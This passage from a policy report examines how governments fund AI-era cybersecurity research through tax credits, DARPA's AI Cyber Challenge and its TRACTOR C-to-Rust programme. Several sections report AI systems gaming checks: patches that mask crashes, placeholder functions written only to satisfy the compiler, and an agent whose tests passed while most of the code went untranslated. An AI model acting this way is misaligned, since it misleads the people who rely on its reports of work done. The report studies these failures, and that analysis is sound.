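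This is at least as impressive as the evidence for grants, but a general credit makes all research cheaper by the same proportion, so it doesn't change how a company ranks its projects. The $10 million security tool described earlier is worth $2 million to each of 50 organisations. With a 25 per cent credit, an organisation would still have to pay $7.5 million to gain $2 million, so it would not build the tool. The credit would have to exceed 80 per cent for any of them to build it alone. Yet a 25 per cent credit would make a project that costs $10 million and earns its owner $9 million profitable, whether or not it benefits anyone else.

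The extra research therefore comes from projects that were already nearly profitable. Some of these will be resilience projects, particularly at cybersecurity companies. But the credit is too small to matter for projects that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. Universities and charities, which lead most of AISI's 20 projects, generally can't claim it.

A government could offer a special rate for resilience research only, but tax inspectors would then have to decide whether a new fraud filter protects society or just the company's profits. Every company with a borderline project would describe it as resilience research, because at a rate above 80 per cent that description would be worth a great deal of money. The government would again be judging projects one by one, as AISI's reviewers did, but after the money had been spent.

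## The AI Cyber Challenge, a US prize competition

A prize, like a tax credit, pays out after the work, but only for a result that the funder has described in advance. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, offered $29.5 million to teams whose software could find and repair security flaws without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, organised the competition. DARPA's health counterpart, ARPA-H, joined in 2024 and committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the systems into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

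The contest focused on open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it, but volunteers with little funding maintain much of it.

### From 42 teams to seven

Each team had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds software flaws, proves they are real and repairs them. Most systems searched for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. They also had a language model read the code, look for likely mistakes and write inputs to trigger them. An input that causes a crash is a "proof of vulnerability", because anyone can run it and see that the flaw exists. The system then wrote a code change, or patch, to repair the flaw, rebuilt the program, and checked that it no longer crashed on that input and still passed its usual tests.

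Forty-two teams entered. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers planted 59 flaws in copies of five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. DARPA (2024) awarded the seven best teams $2 million each and a place in the final a year later. The top three finalists would win $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Seven small businesses had also received $1 million each near the start, including the New York security company Trail of Bits (2025), which later came second. More than two-thirds of the money was therefore awarded before the final, so teams did not have to finance two years of work in the hope of winning at the end.

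The semifinal also exposed mistakes in the rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the organisers fixed. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its own system had first proved the flaw, which was unfair to systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team. Teams in the semifinal also had to spend a lot of time adapting their systems to each program, so the final used the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests more than 1,000 open-source projects.

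Zhang and colleagues give the best account of the contest because they had access to the systems' code and the organisers' database, and held discussions with every team. Their account isn't independent, since Taesoo Kim, who directed the study, also led the winning team, and several co-authors work for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest for DARPA.

DARPA gave the finalists three unscored practice rounds and, after each, data on their systems' performance (DARPA, 2025). The scored round then ran for about 143 hours, with the systems working entirely on their own. They faced 53 challenges, 48 of which counted towards the score. Some challenges involved searching a whole program, while others involved checking only a recent change, as a developer would before accepting new code. The organisers had written most of the planted flaws by hand so that the answers would not be in any language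 model's training data.

Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits for the round, partly thanks to donations from AI companies. No team used up either budget.

### What the points rewarded

| Submission | Points | Work it saves a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | Checking that the flaw is real |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | Writing the repair |
| Verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 | Separating real flaws from false alarms |
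| Bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 | Working out which reports belong together |

These weights respond to a problem for the maintainers of open-source projects, who already receive more AI-written reports than they can handle. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of unconfirmed AI-written submissions. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them valid reports without patches. Under DARPA's rules, a team that only found flaws could not do well, because a patch was worth three times as much as a proof.

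Submissions fell in value from full points at the start of a challenge to half at the deadline. This encouraged speed but still rewarded repair more than discovery, since a last-minute patch earned 3 points and an immediate proof of a flaw earned only 2. Bundles could lose points because a report that pairs a flaw with the wrong patch can waste more of a maintainer's time than no report.

The organisers also penalised inaccuracy by multiplying a team's score on each challenge by a factor that depended on the share of its submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6 per cent, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. At 20 per cent, a team would lose 41 per cent of its score. Teams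 could therefore submit some experimental answers with little penalty, but would lose much more if most of their submissions were wrong guesses.

Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals from the US and South Korea, lost 16.3 points to the penalty for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without penalties, Theori would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

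The rules were less strict about repetition. A correct proof that duplicated an earlier one did not count as inaccurate, so every team submitted proofs as fast as it could. One system, Lacrosse, broke down early and produced little except 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, which no maintainer would want to receive.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that advised the organisers, had pushed for two years for rules that would make maintainers' lives easier, its project manager Jeff Diecks recalls on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Such advice is valuable in any prize contest because entrants will build whatever the scoring rewards, even where the scoring is mistaken.

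### What the systems found and repaired

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to produce a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The finalists found 54 of the planted flaws, which some sources report as 77 per cent and others as 86 per cent. At the award ceremony, the contest's manager, Carney, divided 54 by 70 planted flaws (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The organisers later decided that there had been only 63, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), but reports from the time still give the lower percentage. The corrected announcement also wrongly states that teams patched 68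 per cent of "the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 flaws they patched were 68 per cent of all 63 planted flaws, but 80 per cent of the 54 identified.

The systems improved much more at finding flaws than at repairing the ones they had found. This comparison is rough because the final used different programs, larger budgets and newer models. The totals also combine the results of seven systems, so a hospital that installed only one would probably find fewer than 86 per cent of comparable flaws.

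The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, along with 11 patches, all for programs written in Java and none for those in C. The count rose as people checked the results. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws, of which the systems patched 12. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports that security engineers reproduced 27 issues. Her organisation, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, helped report them to the maintainers.

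Not all of the 27 mattered for security. Some projects had already fixed the problem, and others didn't consider it a problem. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft Office files, warn users to expect errors of any kind when it processes documents, so they don't count a document that causes an error as a security flaw. Woeste suggests that the systems check a project's documentation before reporting anything to the project.

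DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. This is the teams' total spending on computing and models, $359,000, divided by the number of successful submissions of any kind. That implies roughly 2,400 successes, far more than the 54 planted flaws, so a "task" is much less than a repaired flaw. Dividing the same total by the 43 planted flaws that teams repaired gives about $8,300 each. This overestimates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were paying to work on the same flaws. Neither figure includes salaries or prizes. DARPA compares the $152 with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw, but those payments must also cover the outsiders' time.

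### Why the winner won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, scored nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once the systems had prepared it for testing. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making much progress around that point, probably because their disks filled up. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

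Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the challenges were. Basic fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They then gave the proof for each flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and asked it to write a patch. Claude Code used a model that had been available to the finalists, and it correctly repaired 33 flaws. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied such standard methods would have placed in the top three.

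The teams' more ambitious ideas still had some use. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that basic fuzzing missed, mostly in challenges that pointed to a recent change in the code. Language models were good at working out what kind of input would reach the changed code, such as a correctly structured spreadsheet. But the contest mainly rewarded wide coverage of fairly ordinary flaws, and a team with brilliant methods lost to one with good methods because its disk was full. Rewarding coverage and reliability is reasonable if the aim is a usable tool.

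The most worrying finding is that some patches passed every automatic test and were still wrong. Experts who reviewed Claude Code's patches by hand rejected 38 per cent of those that had passed. The rate was 46 per cent for a simpler patching tool, 21 per cent for Trail of Bits and 16 per cent for Team Atlanta. Some bad patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of steps. Others broke something that the tests did not cover, such as one that produced the wrong colours at the edges of images.

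Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports a larger review with a similar result. Researchers checked 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong in this way. Maintainers therefore still have to read each patch, so the systems save them the work of writing a repair but much less of the work of deciding whether to trust it.

### Publishing the systems

To accept any prize money, finalists had to agree to publish their systems under an open-source licence, and all seven did. AISI's systemic safety grants had a similar condition.

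Although all seven systems had been published, Chin and colleagues examined them more than half a year after the final and found them largely unusable by anyone but the teams that had built them. The systems depended on the cloud set-up that DARPA had provided for the contest and then shut down. Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had released a version or instructions for running their system locally, and Trail of Bits' version works on a laptop. But nobody could combine the best flaw-finder from one system with the best patcher from another without rebuilding one of them.

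Chin and colleagues, several of whom belong to Team Atlanta, built a free framework called OSS-CRS to solve these problems. It lets different systems run on an ordinary machine, exchange results and stay within a spending limit. They moved Team Atlanta's system to the framework, tried it on eight projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. OpenSSF began hosting the framework in April 2026.

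DARPA could have prevented some of this by including cost or ease of installation in the score. A team with $135,000 of computing and credits for one week has no reason to design for a volunteer with one computer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a category with tight resource limits.

### Paying for adoption

DARPA did try to encourage adoption, with another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. The money came in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). By the end of the scheme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. They earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. For a funder who wants to find flaws in software that people use, that average is a better guide to the price than $152.

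About 40 per cent of the adoption money went unclaimed. It's not clear why, but the finalists' experience suggests that dealing with people was harder than finding flaws. When teams sent patches directly to projects, some maintainers found this too aggressive. The group that OpenSSF had set up for the teams suggested that they first describe the flaw and how they found it, and attach the patch as an option. The maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, were grateful for the reports and for help with testing their code.

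Teams kept using their systems on open-source projects after the payments ended. Woeste reports that the team behind the FuzzingBrain system found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36 when she wrote. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of those flaws. The number of fixes is more useful than the number of flaws found, because finding a flaw protects no one until someone installs the fix.

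Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower. The organisers held regular meetings with more than 40 government agencies, Axios reported. Yet by May 2026 Theori had agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the company, told Cybersecurity Dive that some did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. The most successful project seems to be Trail of Bits' work with the US health department on medical devices. The company had to build a new system because the software on such devices usually comes without readable source code.

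### Whether stronger AI models have overtaken the systems

The finalists relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far weaker than those available now. In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Models like this make many of the finalists' methods less useful, particularly the elaborate workflows some teams designed to compensate for weak models.

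Several finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools remain much cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude without realising it and get little useful information. Brunson is not a neutral source, because his company builds one of the alternatives. The finalists' systems also use commercial models, including Claude, and can cost over $1,000 an hour if nobody limits their spending, as Chin and colleagues note. Any price advantage comes from using models sparingly, which a company could also learn to do with a newer model.

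The parts that check a model's work are the most likely to last. Whichever model finds a flaw, someone still has to run the proof, rebuild the program with the patch and test it. Engineers can plug a stronger model into a system that already does this. The collection of planted flaws should also help researchers compare new tools, at least until the answers appear in models' training data. The systems are dual use, since attackers can download them too.

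### How much of the progress the prize caused

The rise from 37 to 86 per cent may be partly due to better models, which improved considerably in the year between the two rounds. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) mentions that Google and Microsoft had recently announced AI projects that were finding bugs. Automatic bug discovery would almost certainly have progressed without DARPA.

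The experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the teams added. Between them, Claude Code and the simpler patching tool could repair 36 of the planted flaws, while the seven finalists repaired 43. This modest difference understates the teams' achievement, because the two tools received a proof of each flaw and worked under laboratory conditions, whereas the finalists' systems usually had to find and prove the flaw while managing dozens of other challenges. Even so, estimates of the prize's effect should use what general tools could already do as the baseline.

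The prize probably influenced repair more than discovery, because the scoring favoured repair and other AI tools mostly reported flaws without fixing them. It also made the code public, which a company might not have done. Kathleen Fisher, who directed DARPA's information office, said the entrants had initially expected traditional tools to win, but learned during the contest how much AI could add.

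Nobody has measured the competition's effects against a comparison group. Researchers could follow the teams that narrowly missed the final to see whether they built similar systems without the $2 million, as Howell did with energy companies that narrowly missed a grant. But with one cut-off and 42 teams, the study would provide very weak evidence. Interviews with the eliminated teams would still be useful for learning which ones carried on after the money stopped.

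### What other prizes have achieved

Better evidence comes from farming. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. For part of that period, the society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, so the year in which a type of machine came up did not depend on how promising it was. This matters because a society that chooses categories freely may offer prizes for whatever inventors are already excited about, in which case a burst of invention would have happened anyway.

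The prizes attracted many more entrants and improved the quality of patents at the time. The effect on patents was especially clear under the rotation scheme. The economists also found that the prizes did not merely divert inventors from other work, which is good evidence that a prize can produce additional research. Medals had more effect than money, perhaps because farmers used them to decide which machines to buy.

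Prestige may have mattered to DARPA's entrants too. The organisers announced the winners at DEF CON, a famous hacker conference, and Theori's members regularly compete in hacking contests for fun. A smaller first prize might have attracted almost as much effort. Cutting the semifinal awards would have been riskier, because prestige alone would not have paid a team's engineers for another year.

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Fiona Murray, Scott Stern and colleagues (2012) studied how a large modern prize works in practice. They followed the automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of petrol, by observing the contest, interviewing people involved and surveying the teams. They found that defining the target was much more complicated than economic theory tends to assume, that entrants had many motives besides the cash, and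 that running the contest fairly was a large job that theorists had mostly ignored.

DARPA had an unusually easy target to define, since a program either crashes or doesn't, but it still needed two years, more than 100 partner organisations and a major revision of the rules after the semifinal. It also miscounted the flaws it had planted. Five challenges in the final could not count towards the score because they lacked the test code that the systems needed. DARPA most wanted to reward correct patches, but its automatic checks could not fully establish whether a patch was correct.

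### When to use a prize

A prize suits a problem if the funder can test solutions cheaply and doesn't know which approach will work. Software repair meets both conditions. The finalists ranged from teams that relied mostly on traditional fuzzing to Theori, which gave language models as much freedom as possible, and reviewers in 2023 would have struggled to pick the winner. A prize would have been a poor way to fund the Turing Institute's work on disinformation after terror attacks, because no test could have ranked rival plans for a crisis that hadn't happened yet.

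Prizes also lead entrants to duplicate a lot of work. All seven finalists separately built the same basic tools for tracking spending and testing patches, and they could not share them because they were competing. Working separately is worthwhile when it produces a variety of methods, but not for basic tools like these. A funder can reduce the duplication by providing common tools at the start, as OSS-CRS now does for anyone building a similar system.

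The hardest problem for resilience research is getting the results used after the award. The inventor of a better plough could sell it to farmers, so the agricultural society did not have to arrange its use. A free tool for volunteers has no such market, and a hospital may not have the staff to run a new tool. A funder that wants people to use the result has to make usability part of the contest, for example by testing entries on an ordinary computer and having maintainers judge the patches. Otherwise it should expect to pay for adoption separately. DARPA's finalists left $570,000 unclaimed, which suggests that money alone may not be enough.

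## DARPA's programme to translate C code into Rust

The systems from the AI Cyber Challenge repair security flaws one at a time. DARPA is also paying researchers to rid old software of the most common kind of serious flaw by translating the software from the programming language C into a newer language, Rust. This programme, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), started work in June 2025. Instead of offering a prize, DARPA hired six rival teams to work on a problem it chose, and it can stop paying any team that does badly.

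### How C programs misuse memory

A C program can read or write memory it should not touch, because C leaves it to the programmer to prevent this. TRACTOR's manager, Dan Wallach (2026), gives an example in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. A program reserves space for an eight-character password and records next to it whether the password was right. Someone who types a longer password can overwrite that record, and the program lets them in. In the similar Heartbleed flaw of 2014, the encryption software OpenSSL did not check a message's stated length against its actual length, so attackers could read sensitive data stored beyond the end of the message.

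Wallach says memory flaws account for roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows. These flaws persist despite decades of programmer training, testing and automatic scanning.

Rust prevents most of them, and its programs run about as fast as C programs. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long. Programmers can get around these rules in sections they mark "unsafe", and sometimes must, for instance to exchange data with C code. A translation that is mostly unsafe sections therefore adds little protection. Safe Rust can still contain other mistakes, such as the one that crashed programs at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 and caused an outage.

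Google's Android phone software provides the best evidence that switching to safer languages works. Memory flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, according to *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) on Google's security blog. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall just because other flaws became more common.

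These figures are stronger evidence for using Rust than for translating old code into it. Google left most of its old code alone and wrote new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Its engineers argued that this was enough to reduce the numbers, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. Translating old code should therefore prevent fewer flaws per line than writing new code safely. But AI is making it easier to search old code for flaws that people missed, and Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

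### How DARPA runs the programme

AISI asked researchers for ideas and funded the best ones, whereas DARPA usually starts with a manager's idea for a programme. Wallach, a computer scientist on leave from Rice University, dates the idea of replacing C to December 2022. DARPA announced TRACTOR in July 2024 and took proposals until November. The teams started in June 2025, two and a half years after the idea. DARPA had a military reason to act, since the Department of Defense keeps systems for decades and depends unusually heavily on languages like C (DARPA, 2024).

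DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* asks for automatic translations as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. The manager leaves the method to the teams, which Wallach says take very different approaches. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a system from a group of companies and universities, in which AI proposes changes and conventional program analysis restricts and checks them. Intel's team has a language model translate one small piece at a time, while ordinary software decides which piece comes next and what the model sees. Aarno Labs (2025), a Boston research company, also won a contract.

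Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that a fourth team, from the universities of Wisconsin–Madison, California at Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois, received $5 million. If all six awards were that size, they would total $30 million, about the same as the prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge. The real total could be quite different, because contracts vary and DARPA also pays for the testing.

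DARPA pays the teams while they work. In return they accept deadlines and required results, and Wallach warns prospective contractors that "low performers might be cut". This gives DARPA some of the discipline of a prize without leaving all the risk with the teams. The drawback is that much depends on one person's choice of problem, and since DARPA managers stay for only about four years, that person may leave before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

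### Independent tests

A manager can stop weak teams fairly only if someone else measures their work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military, does this for TRACTOR. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. The laboratory runs the C program and the Rust translation on the same inputs and compares their outputs. It also measures how much of the Rust is unsafe, how natural the code would look to a Rust programmer, and how fast it runs. The laboratory shows teams some of the programs six months in advance and keeps others hidden.

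The first set of programs avoids the features of C that are hardest to express in Rust. The second set uses those features and includes a few programs from a contest for C code written to hide what it really does. There are also three larger projects. The latest is a modified version, around 100,000 lines long, of libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files.

These measures are not easy to automate. One team produced a safe version of a function and an unsafe outer layer that was supposed to call it, but the outer layer did all the work itself and never called the safe version. An evaluator who checked only whether a safe version existed would have missed this.

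The six teams correctly translated an average of 82.2 per cent of the programs in the first set, according to official results quoted in *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026). The best team translated 98.7 per cent correctly and the worst 48 per cent. Wallach thought it was too early to name winners or losers because the programs were small and purpose-written.

For the harder second set, Intel reports in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) that its system fully translated 75 of the 80 projects using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 70 using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In these runs, the system could use expert-written tests to correct its mistakes. Without the tests, it fully translated 73 and 63 projects, respectively.

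Intel also translated a libgit2 program of about 112,000 lines into entirely safe Rust. The translation was done in about 4,600 pieces, which cost an average of 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. The result compiled, but some commands crashed at once, partly because the model had left some functions as empty placeholders that satisfied the compiler. A developer working with an AI assistant needed eight hours and $6.50 to get the program through a standard benchmark. The repaired program also gave exactly correct output for one command on one large collection of files. The work was cheap, but these two results are far from proof that the whole program works.

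### Correct, safe or both

Making a translation both correct and safe is harder than making it one or the other. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) ran several translators on 338 test cases from TRACTOR. Their own system, ACTOR, gives an off-the-shelf AI agent a short set of instructions and has it check its work against the original program. The table shows one encryption library, SPHINCS+, separately because it can be built in 128 configurations, each counted as a test case.

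| Translator | SPHINCS+ cases passed (of 128) | Other cases passed (of 210) | Share of code that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR, using the Kiro agent | 128 | 197 | 50% |
| ACTOR, using Claude Code | 116 | 203 | 53% |
| C2Rust, an older tool without AI | 0 | 204 | 70% |
| One request to GPT-5.4 | 0 | 154 | 10% |
| SmartC2Rust, an AI tool built for safety | 0 | 40 | 2% |

ACTOR has the best overall score, 325 of 338, but only because C2Rust failed all 128 SPHINCS+ cases due to a single inconsistency in the original code. On everything else, C2Rust did slightly better without any AI, by copying C's unsafe patterns almost line by line. SmartC2Rust produced very safe code, but its translations rarely worked, partly because it can't handle libraries without extra manual work. Some unsafe code is unavoidable in these tests, since many translations have to work as drop-in replacements for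 C libraries. Still, a pass rate alone is a poor measure of how much security a translation adds.

Pass rates can also be wrong. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) re-tested the published output of eleven AI translators, including ACTOR, on new inputs. All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs. In one case, a command to print the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines. The translators' own checks had passed 86 of the faulty translations, almost always because those checks included no input that would reveal the problem. The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught as few as 20 per cent of the errors deliberately planted in one system's code.

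AI agents can also give a false impression of success. When Farrukh and colleagues used a standard coding agent without extra supervision, its translations compiled and passed their tests, but it had translated only 64.4 per cent of the functions and 3 per cent of the tests.

### What TRACTOR adds

Commercial AI models have improved so much since 2022 that someone would have built decent translators without DARPA. Intel's results depend heavily on which company's model it uses, and ACTOR needs little more than a good agent and a page of instructions. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the National University of Singapore, translated six interpreters (programs that run other programs) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into safe Rust. Each translation needed one to eleven brief human interventions.

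Wallach answers that evidence is harder to produce than translations. Old programs often have poor tests and no written specification, so the code is the only record of what they should do. A team that has relied on a C program for 20 years will want strong reasons to abandon it. Hassnain's findings support him. TRACTOR's most useful product so far may therefore be its public tests, which researchers outside the programme already use. Intel's work on generating tests is also promising. Its agent wrote tests for 68 C libraries at an average cost of $13.20. The tests exercised an average of 88 per cent of the possible branches in the code and guided translation about as well as tests written by experts.

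Nobody has yet shown that TRACTOR has reduced attacks or that operators of important systems have adopted its translations. Wallach expects open-source projects and defence contractors to be enthusiastic. But maintainers in the AI Cyber Challenge were wary even of small patches, and they may be warier of a translation, which replaces all the code they know.

### The record of DARPA-style agencies

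DARPA's supporters cite the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft as successes. The standard criticism is that they pick these examples after the fact. An agency that funds hundreds of risky programmes will have some famous successes even if its method is no better than anyone else's, and some of the successes would have happened without it. A fair list would include Strategic Computing, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme failed to achieve its central aim, machine intelligence, as Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

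In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and colleagues argue that DARPA's funding model suits young technologies with a clear mission, in fields where the usual sources of research money work badly. C-to-Rust translation fitted this description well in 2022. It fits less well now that commercial AI agents can do much of the work, although testing and proof still fit.

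Better evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US energy department agency modelled on DARPA. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 companies that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and similar companies. The funded companies patented considerably more than every comparison group. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-technology start-ups. The study is inconclusive because it covered only 25 funded companies and the funding wasn't awarded by lottery, but it suggests that such agencies are better at producing inventions than at getting them to market.

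TRACTOR's public tests make it somewhat harder to pick out successes after the fact. DARPA set the tests before the teams had results, and the record includes both the worst team's score of 48 per cent and the best team's 98.7 per cent.

### The Great Refactor

TRACTOR develops methods, but someone would still have to apply them to the world's important C code. In *The Great Refactor*, published in 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite widely used but neglected open-source libraries in Rust. The target is 100 million lines by 2030 for $100 million, according to daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*.

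The Great Refactor's budget works out to $1 per line. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 per line, whereas Intel paid just over 2 cents per line for AI to produce its first draft of libgit2. At Intel's rate, almost all of the dollar would be left to pay people. A reviewer earning $100 an hour would have about 35 seconds per line to check the translation, fix it and persuade the project's maintainers to accept it. This may be enough for simple code with good tests, but it looks tight for a complicated library without them.

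IFP's *Emerging Technology* explains that companies don't already do this because, although each has a reason to secure its own code, nobody coordinates work on code that volunteers maintain for everyone. The daily.dev summary lists other obstacles: Rust experts are scarce, humans have to be able to maintain the translated code, and nobody has yet secured the $100 million. It puts the limit for reliable supervised translation at about 5,000 lines. Results from Intel and from Wang and colleagues suggest this limit is already out of date, provided someone repairs the output.

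Since $100 million would not cover everything, Wallach would begin with parsers, the parts of programs that read files and messages from outside. Attackers can reach them easily, and he suggests that hand-written parsers may account for 80 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. If so, translating a small fraction of the code could yield most of the benefit.

### Dual use and the balance between attack and defence

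Funders of security research have to worry about dual use, the possibility that a tool will help attackers as well as defenders. Translating C into Rust is unusually favourable to defenders.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, using the same tool, which finds each flaw with probability *p*. Defenders fix whatever they find. On average, attackers then know about 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that defenders have missed. A tool that finds 10 per cent of flaws leaves attackers with 9, one that finds half leaves them with 25, and one that finds 90 per cent leaves them with 9 again. Improving the tool therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe describe this pattern in more general terms in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

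If a translation into Rust removes 70 of the 100 flaws, attackers' share falls by 70 per cent, to 2.7, 7.5 and 2.7 in the three cases, however good the flaw-finding tool is. This estimate does not depend on predicting how quickly flaw-finding will improve or who will be better at it. If the translation added ten new flaws as serious as the old ones, the reduction would still be 60 per cent. The advantage disappears only if translation adds as many serious flaws as it removes. Hassnain's 160 defects are a reason for caution, though many of them would annoy users without helping an intruder.

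The calculation leaves out people who never install the new version. They may be worse off, because a published translation that adds a missing check reveals where the old program was weak. A translator that recognises dangerous C code can also be used to find flaws, and a safer open-source library also protects the criminals and hostile governments that use it. These drawbacks are real, but they seem small compared with those of publishing a tool whose main purpose is to find flaws.

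In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues argue that governments and donors should influence the order in which technologies arrive, by advancing those that reduce risk and, where possible, delaying those that increase it. A protective technology might make a risky one safer, defend against it, or replace it, as solar power replaces coal. Rust both replaces C and defends against hackers who use AI.

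One objection is that nobody can predict the balance between attack and defence well enough to guide funding. Experts often fail to foresee how technologies will be used. A funder that avoided everything with an obvious offensive use would have rejected automated bug-finding programs, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a tool that mainly helped defenders.

Sandbrink and colleagues reply that prediction is sometimes possible, which is enough for a funder. DARPA can see that removing memory flaws from a program makes it harder to attack without forecasting the future of cyberwar. It can favour projects that would be beneficial under many different assumptions, and leave the doubtful ones to funders with better information. If DARPA is wrong about Rust, it mainly loses the money it spent.

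This reply is much more convincing as a case for advancing protective research than for delaying risky research, because a mistaken delay also deprives society of the good the technology would have done. Bernardi and colleagues point out that better protection makes it safer to release AI models openly. A funder can count this as another benefit, but it depends on hospitals, utilities and software maintainers installing the safer code.

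## The UK government as first customer for AI security tools

DARPA is paying teams to develop translators that others may not adopt. A government can also commission research as a future user, by asking companies to develop something one of its departments needs and then trying it there. On 31 August 2026 the UK government opened a programme of this kind for AI companies, the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme. One of the first four challenges concerns the risks of AI agents. The government set it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its technical authority on cybersecurity.

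### Paying for a product that doesn't exist yet

Suppose a hospital wants software to detect when a hacker has taken control of one of its AI agents, and nothing on the market does this well. The government could give researchers a grant to study the problem, wait to buy a finished product, or pay two or three companies to build prototypes and test them on the hospital's systems. The last option is called pre-commercial procurement. In the version the European Commission recommended in 2007, several companies work in parallel on designs, then prototypes, then a field test, and the buyer can drop the weakest after each stage.

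| | Grant | Pre-commercial procurement | Ordinary purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money pays for | Research that the recipient proposes | Developing and testing a solution to the buyer's problem | A finished product |
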